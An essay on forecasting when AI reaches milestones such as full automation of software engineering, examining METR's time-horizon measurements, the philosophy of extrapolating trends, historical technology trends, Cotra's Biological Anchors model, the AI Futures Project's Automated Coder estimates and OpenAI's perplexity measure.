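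Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 in 2024 and about every 210 over the longer run. The speed-up might have been a single jump with the release of OpenAI's o3 model, followed by something closer to the old pace. Companies had greatly expanded their training and OpenAI had released GPT-5, but neither had produced a very large leap. He cut his estimate for 2029 from 25% to 15%, and for 2033 from 50% to 45%.

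He didn't give likelihood ratios, but we can calculate them from his numbers. Going from 25% to 15% takes the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, a ratio of 0.53, so he was treating the year's results as nearly twice as probable if full automation would not come by 2029 as if it would. The ratio for 2033 is 0.82. It is closer to 1 partly because, although the missing leap counted against early automation, the steady progress made him more willing to believe that the trend would last.

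He also worked backwards to get the lower figure for 2029. He thought full automation would probably come well over a year after AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require the time horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave this about a 25% chance.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model. OpenAI may have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run while developing stronger systems privately. If so, an unimpressive release was likely whether or not automation was close, and its likelihood ratio should be near 1. This is a good objection to an update based on GPT-5 alone, but a weaker one to Greenblatt's, which also used the year's other models.

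He was still sceptical that autumn, when he wrote in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected the company's prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. Then Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and soon afterwards Opus 4.6, did better than he had expected. He also saw AI systems complete software projects that would have taken people months or years, provided the results were easy to check. By April 2026 he had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to perhaps 26%, almost exactly where he had started, but he warned that his numbers were unstable. He wrote that his main mistake had been to expect time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, when they seemed to be about twenty times as long. He had also seen evidence on the other side, such as AI's poor judgement about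 which ideas were worth pursuing.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's spring update noticed that, under the latest trend, AI would reach the threshold of month-long tasks only about six months earlier, yet Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected progress to be faster, AI itself to help more, and the trend to steepen sooner. Each change could justify some movement, but all three rest partly on the same few models, so he had to be careful not to count those models' results three times.

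The return to 26% doesn't show that 15% was a mistake. A well-calibrated forecast of 15% can have up to a 58% chance of later rising to 26%. If more than 58% of such forecasts rose that far, and 26% of those came true, then more than 15% of the original claims would come true. But 15% would be a mistake if the forecaster could have predicted the rise, because he should then have raised the estimate at once.

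According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), most of it due to AI. This was Greenblatt's second large surprise of the year towards faster progress, after one towards slower progress in 2025. Three surprises are too few to establish a bias, but if the next few are also towards faster progress, he has probably been adjusting his estimate too little each time.

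## Extending a trend into the future

Greenblatt moved his estimates up and down largely because of one measured trend, the growth of AI's time horizon. Anyone who uses that trend to draw a conclusion about 2027 assumes that it will continue. David Hume held that no argument can justify this kind of assumption. Logic can't, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course tomorrow. Experience can't either, because even if past patterns have usually continued, we still have to assume that they will keep doing so.

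Hume's argument applies to sunrises as much as to AI, so it gives no reason to trust a chart of AI progress less than any other chart. Nelson Goodman raised a more practical difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before a certain future date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

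Similarly, "AI's time horizon doubles every four months" and "AI's time horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2026, then every four years" fit the same measurements. Trends sometimes slow abruptly, and nobody can tell from past measurements alone when one will, so the second description can't be ruled out just because it sounds contrived. Goodman thought people should extend descriptions they have long used successfully, such as "green", but that is little help with time horizon, a measure that dates from 2025.

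In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), John Norton argues that particular facts about the subject, rather than any general rule, separate good inductions from bad ones. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of a pure element nearly always share a melting point. An argument of the same form would not justify concluding that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do, since "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

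A critic can reply that chemists learned this fact about elements by induction, so Hume's problem applies to that induction too. Philosophers still argue about whether Norton can answer this objection. The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster, because people who disagree about AI in 2027 usually agree about ordinary facts such as what chips cost.

On Norton's view, a trend is only as good as the reasons for expecting its causes to persist. A forecaster can examine those reasons by asking:

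1. How does anyone measure the quantity, and does the method still work at today's levels?
2. Which curve did the forecaster fit, and to which stretch of data?
3. What has been driving the growth?
4. Can those causes continue until the date in question?
5. How far past the data does the forecast go?

### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and measured each task by how long a human expert needs. The easiest are 66 single-step software tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest include machine learning research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

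METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who needs two hours and another who needs eight give a length of four. Each AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success as a function of the task's length. One way to write it is

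P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Todd gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and only one hour at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.53. The curve then gives the model a 37% chance of completing a 40-hour task and a horizon of about eight seconds at 99% success. The eight-second figure isn't credible, because it lies far from the middle of the curve, where the data can test it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that reliability is the main problem with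 current AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it.

Other critics object to the tasks and to the people METR timed on them. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample was very small and biased. He also points to differences from real work that METR itself lists: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks limit the resources available, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It adds that its testers probably take longer than people doing similar work in their own jobs, because they have less context.

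Errors in the human times would matter most if they changed the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty about each task's length. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis did not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. In that case, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the time horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

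### The top of the range

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and it has been running out of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger collection nearly saturated.

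When only a few tasks are hard enough, one or two lucky successes can change the result a lot. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and METR's staff asked people not to treat the figure as certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

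In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and the rest of its title warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A trend can therefore continue in one kind of task while models lag well behind in another.

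### From a doubling time to a date

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time it needs to reach a target is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, AI needs log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings, to reach tasks of that length. At four months per doubling this takes about 14 months, and at seven months it takes about 24. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the dates are around May 2027 and March 2028. The measurement's interval widens the range further:

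| Present horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

The projected date depends on the logarithm of the starting level, so errors in that level move the date less than people might expect. If every human time were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the date would move by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. Naam thinks the chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in real work, but he acknowledges that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At four months each, those take a little over two years. His case therefore also depends on his argument that real-world horizons are growing more slowly.

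An error in the doubling time affects every doubling, so it matters more the further away the target is. These dates also apply only to 50% success on tasks like METR's, and whether a month-long task is the right target for any particular milestone is a separate question.

### Which stretch of data

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The paper also reported that growth may have sped up in 2024. With the enlarged set of tasks, METR still estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

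The starting year of a trend makes a large difference even to a forecast about a year ahead. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Extending from there to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of about 22 hours using the trend since 2019, 45 hours using the trend since 2023, and 120 hours using the trend since 2024.

Forecasters have used both ends of this range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee notes that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing what AI agents did in February, the writer guessed over 100 hours. Naam reports that Todd later estimated 30–40 hours for the most powerful available models, which is nearer the middle figure. But Todd inferred this figure from Anthropic's index of general capability because the tasks could no longer measure it.

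A forecaster can justify using a short stretch of data by explaining what changed at its start. Without an explanation, choosing the steepest recent part of a chart is risky because random variation will often make some recent part steep. Some of the steepness here comes from the new tasks, which lowered METR's estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

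### Which curve

Several curves can fit the same history and then diverge. All four curves in this table reach 16 hours today. The first is an exponential that doubles every four months. In the second, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the most recent took four months. The last two are S-shaped logistic curves that double every four months at first, then flatten towards a ceiling.

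| Curve | From 1 to 16 hours | From 16 to 167 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 16 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Faster than exponential | 19 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| Ceiling at 200 hours | 16 months | 23 months | never |
| Ceiling at 100 hours | 17 months | never | never |

The histories differ by at most three months, which would be hard to notice when the latest measurement could be from 8.5 to 55 hours. The predictions for when AI could do a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, range from 19 months to never.

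The faster-than-exponential curve reaches infinity after 36 months because its ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI succeeds at least half the time however long the task takes a person, which doesn't require infinite intelligence. Todd gives the usual reason for expecting such a curve, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should manage tasks of several months too. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who can complete multi-week tasks isn't thereby as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years. The strength of this objection depends on whether very long tasks need new skills or mostly more persistence.

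METR found that an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). Much of the fast growth came later, and the shorter doubling times since then could mean that growth is speeding up continuously or that it switched to a higher but steady rate around 2024. There are too few recent models to be sure which.

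METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but one could still exist, since a curve with a ceiling at 100 hours would have looked almost exactly exponential so far.

### What has to continue

A forecaster has to look at the causes of a trend, because fitting a curve to past data won't show whether it will continue. One cause of AI progress is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

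Some of this growth may have come from a change that companies can make only once. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training computation to 50%, it multiplies that input by fifty without buying more chips. Going from 50% to 100% would only double it. If this shift explains the faster pace since 2024, progress should slow again once the shift is complete, unless something else sustains the pace. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came instead from adding tools such as code interpreters and checking programs to the models. Some of these additions might also be hard to repeat.

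*How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies deliberately train for the kinds of tasks METR uses, because customers want those abilities. That demand gives the companies a strong reason to continue, which makes further growth on the chart more likely. But the targeted training also makes the chart a poorer guide to abilities that nobody trains for. METR's reply to such worries is partly reassuring, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons.

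When one model jumps ahead of a trend, what to expect next depends on the cause. Todd noted that Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in only two, judging by Anthropic's own index, and considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests the larger increase. In both cases, later models should return towards the old trend. But if the model learned general skills that make long tasks easier, or if AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, later models should stay above it. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run most plausible, but said a single model wasn't enough to tell.

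A trend over time usually stands in for a trend in money, chips or researchers, because the passage of time doesn't itself cause this progress. Suppose the time horizon has doubled every four months while companies doubled their training computation every six months. The time horizon then doubled three times for every two doublings of computation. If computation starts to double only once a year and the relationship holds, the time horizon will double every eight months.

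Growth in spending has a limit too. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it passes $100 billion in a little over four years. Few companies could pay for that, and fewer still could pay triple that a year later. That is little reason to expect a slowdown in the next year, but considerable reason to doubt that the trend will continue through the 2030s.

### How trends in other technologies turned out

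In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested extrapolation on historical cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They used the earlier years to predict costs in the later ones, and compared six formulas. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially. If production growth changed, their predictions would diverge, just as the two accounts of AI progress above diverge when companies stop increasing computation so quickly.

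In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond worked out how the error grows with distance. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that permanently shift its level. In the simplest version of their model, with m years of past changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the typical error is proportional to

√(τ + τ²/m)

The τ under the root comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from estimating the slope from limited data. A slightly more complicated version, which allows neighbouring shocks to be related, described the actual errors well across 53 technologies.

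With seven years of data, the typical error five years ahead is 2.7 times the error one year ahead, and ten years ahead it is 4.6 times. These errors are in the logarithm of the quantity being forecast, so a typical error of a factor of 1.5 after one year becomes a factor of about 3 after five years and 6.5 after ten. Using only the last three years of data, because the trend looks different over that period, makes the typical error five years ahead about a quarter larger.

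The formula gives AI forecasters a sensible minimum for their uncertainty. It is a minimum partly because these data include only technologies with long records, which leaves out some that stalled early. METR's time horizons also come from tests, and its shortage of long tasks adds an error that market prices don't have.

Trends can also break upwards. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten sudden jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. AI Impacts had looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so large jumps are less common than these numbers suggest. But they do happen, so anyone who expects a trend to break has to consider both directions.

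### Extending the line or expecting a break

People who disagree about whether a trend will continue often disagree about who has the burden of proof. Those who extend the trend argue that it has already survived many obstacles, most of which somebody had expected to stop it, so anyone who predicts a break should say what will cause it and roughly when. Doubters argue that every exponential in a finite world ends, and that a line on a chart doesn't explain why the next few years should resemble the last few, so anyone who extends the trend should show that its causes will persist.

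Moore's law, the favourite example of people who extend trends, gives more reason to doubt the practice than they usually admit. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. He was roughly right, but in 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the law as having held up for more than 50 years, which is true of regular doubling but not of the rate he first gave. Extending the original rate from 1975 to 1985 would have overestimated the number of components by a factor of about 32.

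A second trend in the same chips ended suddenly. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, rose more than a thousandfold from 1971 to 2000, and Intel expected 10-gigahertz chips within about a decade. Speeds reached nearly 4 gigahertz around 2004 and have less than doubled in the two decades since.

Laplace's rule gives a default estimate for someone who knows only how long a trend has lasted. After n years without a break, the chance of k more years is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). In 1995, the trend in components per chip was 30 years old, so its chance of lasting another ten was 31/41, or 76%. In 2000, the trend in processor speed was 29 years old, so its chance was 30/40, or 75%. Despite the similar odds, the trend in components continued, while the trend in processor speed broke within five years.

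In 2000, an engineer who understood how transistors leak current had a specific reason to doubt that chips would keep getting faster, but not that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing. As transistors shrank, engineers lowered the voltage, which let chips run faster without getting much hotter. Below a certain voltage, too much current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, so engineers could not lower the voltage much further, and faster chips overheated. Putting more transistors on a chip didn't depend on running them faster.

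A general limit is much less useful for arguing that a trend will stop soon. In 1995, the smallest features on a chip were about 350 nanometres wide, and silicon atoms were about a quarter of a nanometre apart. If widths halved every four years, they would reach the size of an atom in about 42 years, so shrinking at that rate had to stop by the late 2030s. This was no reason to expect it to stop by 2005.

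METR's trend had lasted about seven years by the end of 2026, so Laplace's rule gives it an 80% chance of continuing for at least two more years without slowing. The faster pace since 2024 has lasted only three years, so its chance of doing the same is 67%. A much higher or lower estimate needs a reason like the engineer's. For 2027, the best reason for doubt is that companies may have used up the one-time gain from expanding reinforcement learning, which would threaten the faster pace more than the older one. Nobody has identified anything like leakage that would stop growth altogether by then, so predicting a complete halt needs more justification than predicting continued growth. For 2035, the greater burden is on the person extending the trend, who has to explain who will pay for the computation.

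## Getting from a measured trend to a milestone

Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that AI's time horizon on METR's tasks will reach a month of human work during 2027. To conclude that companies could then do without their software engineers, the forecaster also has to assume that an AI with a month-long time horizon can do whatever those engineers do. Every forecast that goes from a trend to a milestone needs a linking premise like this one, that the milestone has arrived once the measure reaches a certain value.

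In everyday forecasts, the link between a trend and a milestone is often so familiar that nobody mentions it. Karnofsky gives an example in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* Water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F shows no sign of bubbling, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict that it will bubble if the heating continues. This forecast depends on knowing the boiling point as much as on measuring the temperature. At an altitude of 10,000 feet, water boils at about 194°F. If a pan there warms by two degrees a minute, a cook who extrapolates the temperature correctly but relies on 212°F will expect bubbles 31 minutes after the water passes 150°F, when they will actually appear after 22.

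Nobody has yet seen an AI replace the best researchers, so forecasters can't observe what level of capability that requires and have to infer it from something else. The inference can be badly wrong. As Karnofsky notes, computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. Someone in 1980 who correctly predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion, but assumed that such a computer could also do most other intellectual work, would have been wrong about the other work by decades.

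Doubt about the link between the trend and the milestone should lower the final probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon has an 80% chance of reaching a month by the end of 2027, and that AI would have a 50% chance of being able to replace software engineers if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If the forecaster were certain the time horizon would reach a month, the probability would rise only to 50%.

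### Biological Anchors

Karnofsky considered extending a trend in how impressive AI systems are, but thought that experts would fiercely dispute any scale of impressiveness. He preferred a method that starts from the inputs to AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had developed this method in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*.

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when a company would have that much. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Companies can use more each year because they spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also make each operation more useful, so Cotra forecast effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency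 of the algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this efficiency in terms of how much less computation is needed to reach the same level of ability. If a new technique needs only a third of the computation, the same number of operations provides three times as much effective compute.

Cotra based estimates of the amount of computation required on the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. One candidate was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. For the other candidates, Cotra started from the brain's operations per second, assumed an AI model of roughly comparable power, and calculated the computation needed to train it from the known relationship between a model's size and how much data it needs. Several of these gave medians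 between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the AI has to act before it gets useful feedback.

She gave each candidate a weight. Once there is a requirement, the date follows by division:

years needed = log(FLOP required ÷ FLOP available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

The full calculation used ranges for every input, and its median date was in the early 2050s.

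### How one input moved the date

By 2026 that date looked much too late. Scott Alexander examined why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's report card on Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had come close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, which was impressive because it required foreseeing the boom in data centres. Their big mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means that efficiency triples every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

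Suppose the milestone requires 10^35 FLOP, which is 10^12 times what GPT-3 used. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, effective compute in Davidson's model grew about 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, physical computation grew 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 3.6-fold.

| Yearly growth in physical computation | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to grow by 10^12 | Date, starting from 2020 |
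|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.3× | 30 | 2050 |
| 1.9× | 3.0× | 16 | 2036 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6× | 3.0× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate for algorithms brings the date forward by 14 years, and correcting only the one for physical computation brings it forward by 12, so Alexander probably understates how much the errors in the other inputs mattered. Cotra and Davidson didn't account for companies training their models for longer. That omission, together with some fairly small errors in spending and price, led them to underestimate the growth in physical computation by almost half.

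Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study that retrained six image recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something that nobody has built. In the example above, using the study's rate would have given 2044, so this adjustment accounts for about six of the 14 years. The rest comes from the choice of study. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

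The two kinds of growth may not be separate. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises research from MIT FutureTech, which found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from techniques that help more as training runs get larger. So if companies stopped buying more chips, algorithmic progress would slow too, and the last row of the table would be wrong for another reason.

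### Whether anyone has tested the requirement

Alexander thinks the comparisons with the brain have held up, because they match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. But that argument depends mostly on an impression of how far AI has left to go. The past six years tested Cotra's growth rates but could hardly test her estimate of the computation required, because nobody has built the AI she described and counted the computation it took.

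If effective compute grew as fast as Epoch AI estimated, by late 2026 it reached between 10^29 and 10^30 FLOP, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, which counts against compute requirements below that range but doesn't help in choosing between 10^31 and 10^35 FLOP.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was always the hard part, and that Cotra's candidates were not connected to reality. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary candidate comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the essay argues that there is no apparent reason their nervous systems should matter to how humans evolved. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest candidates cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. That defends the arithmetic well, but two bad candidates that cancel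 out don't make the one between them any better, because averaging reduces error only when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity.

The essay also points out that companies have improved AI without much more training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If longer reasoning can replace a lot of training, a requirement stated only in training computation is too high. A reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it makes little difference in the long run. Both could be right, since an AI researcher that costs more than a human one would still meet some definitions of the milestone.

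An error in the estimated compute requirement now shifts the projected date less than it used to. When effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by two and a half years. When it grows 10.7-fold, the delay is about one year. The range from 10^31 to 10^38 therefore covers almost 18 years at the old rate and only seven at the new one. Faster growth doesn't help if the milestone requires something that training compute can't supply.

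In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) treats the method more modestly, as a way to set plausible limits on the date. This makes the linking premise easier to defend, because it requires only that a certain amount of computation would very probably be enough, not that AI will turn out to need that amount.

### The requirement for an Automated Coder

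The AI Futures Project also forecasts effective compute, but it bases the amount required on what AI systems can do, not on the brain. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the group's model assumed that this milestone arrives when AI reaches a certain time horizon at an 80% success rate.

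Kokotajlo first put the required time horizon at three years of human work. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which makes the date about six months earlier at his estimate of four months per doubling. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, partly because he had also shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

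Neither change explains a median as early as mid-2028, which requires the trend to speed up. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about one hour at 80% success. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months per doubling, which gives a date of late 2029.

It was reasonable for Kokotajlo to lower the requirement if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he had expected from an AI with its time horizon. But the same model gave him a new point on the trend, so he had to avoid counting it twice. The cut also shows how imprecisely he knew the requirement, since he divided it by three after seeing one impressive model.

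Because there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder, the group added two other measures in August. Its favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

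| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The 32 comes from the group's full model, and using it delays the date by only about four months. The estimate of present uplift affects the date much more. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4, and going from 1.2 to 4 moves the date by 20 months. Coding uplift therefore has a clearer link to the milestone than time horizon does, but it is harder to measure.

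The other new measure is revenue. According to Lifland and colleagues, the leading AI developer's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project site objected that competition could hold revenue down however capable AI becomes, and that wider adoption and financing deals could push it up. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge similar problems and give the most weight to uplift.

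### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence that the methods are sound, since three bad methods would probably have given three different dates. But they differ only in how they set the requirement. All three use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in it would move every date in the same direction. One person also chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his.

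The authors' forecasts also differed far more than the results of Kokotajlo's three methods did. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. That was sensible, although the next surprise, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, pointed to earlier dates.

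### A smooth measure and unexpected abilities

So far the difficulty has been finding the level of a measure at which a known milestone arrives. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes a measure for which nobody knew in advance what the milestones would be.

Language models learn in their first stage of training, called pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Log-perplexity is the average surprise of a model at text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its surprise is −ln q, and averaging over N tokens gives

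log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ... + ln q_N)

A lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. The levels Pachocki names, on text from OpenAI's internal codebase, correspond to these typical probabilities:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
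| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The step from 40% to 47% does not suggest that a model will start solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at these levels. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted them.

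Pachocki nevertheless expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This extrapolation is reasonable but vague, because he says he doesn't know what those abilities will be. He also thinks AI could conceivably start producing a flood of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. That forecast has a definite milestone, but he reaches it by analogy with mathematics, and he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments.

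Equal steps in log-perplexity may not mean equal progress either. Text is partly unpredictable, so some log-perplexity is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much. If the unavoidable part is 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable part, and going on to 0.68 removes half of what is left. If the unavoidable part is 0.30, those steps remove only 25% and 17%.

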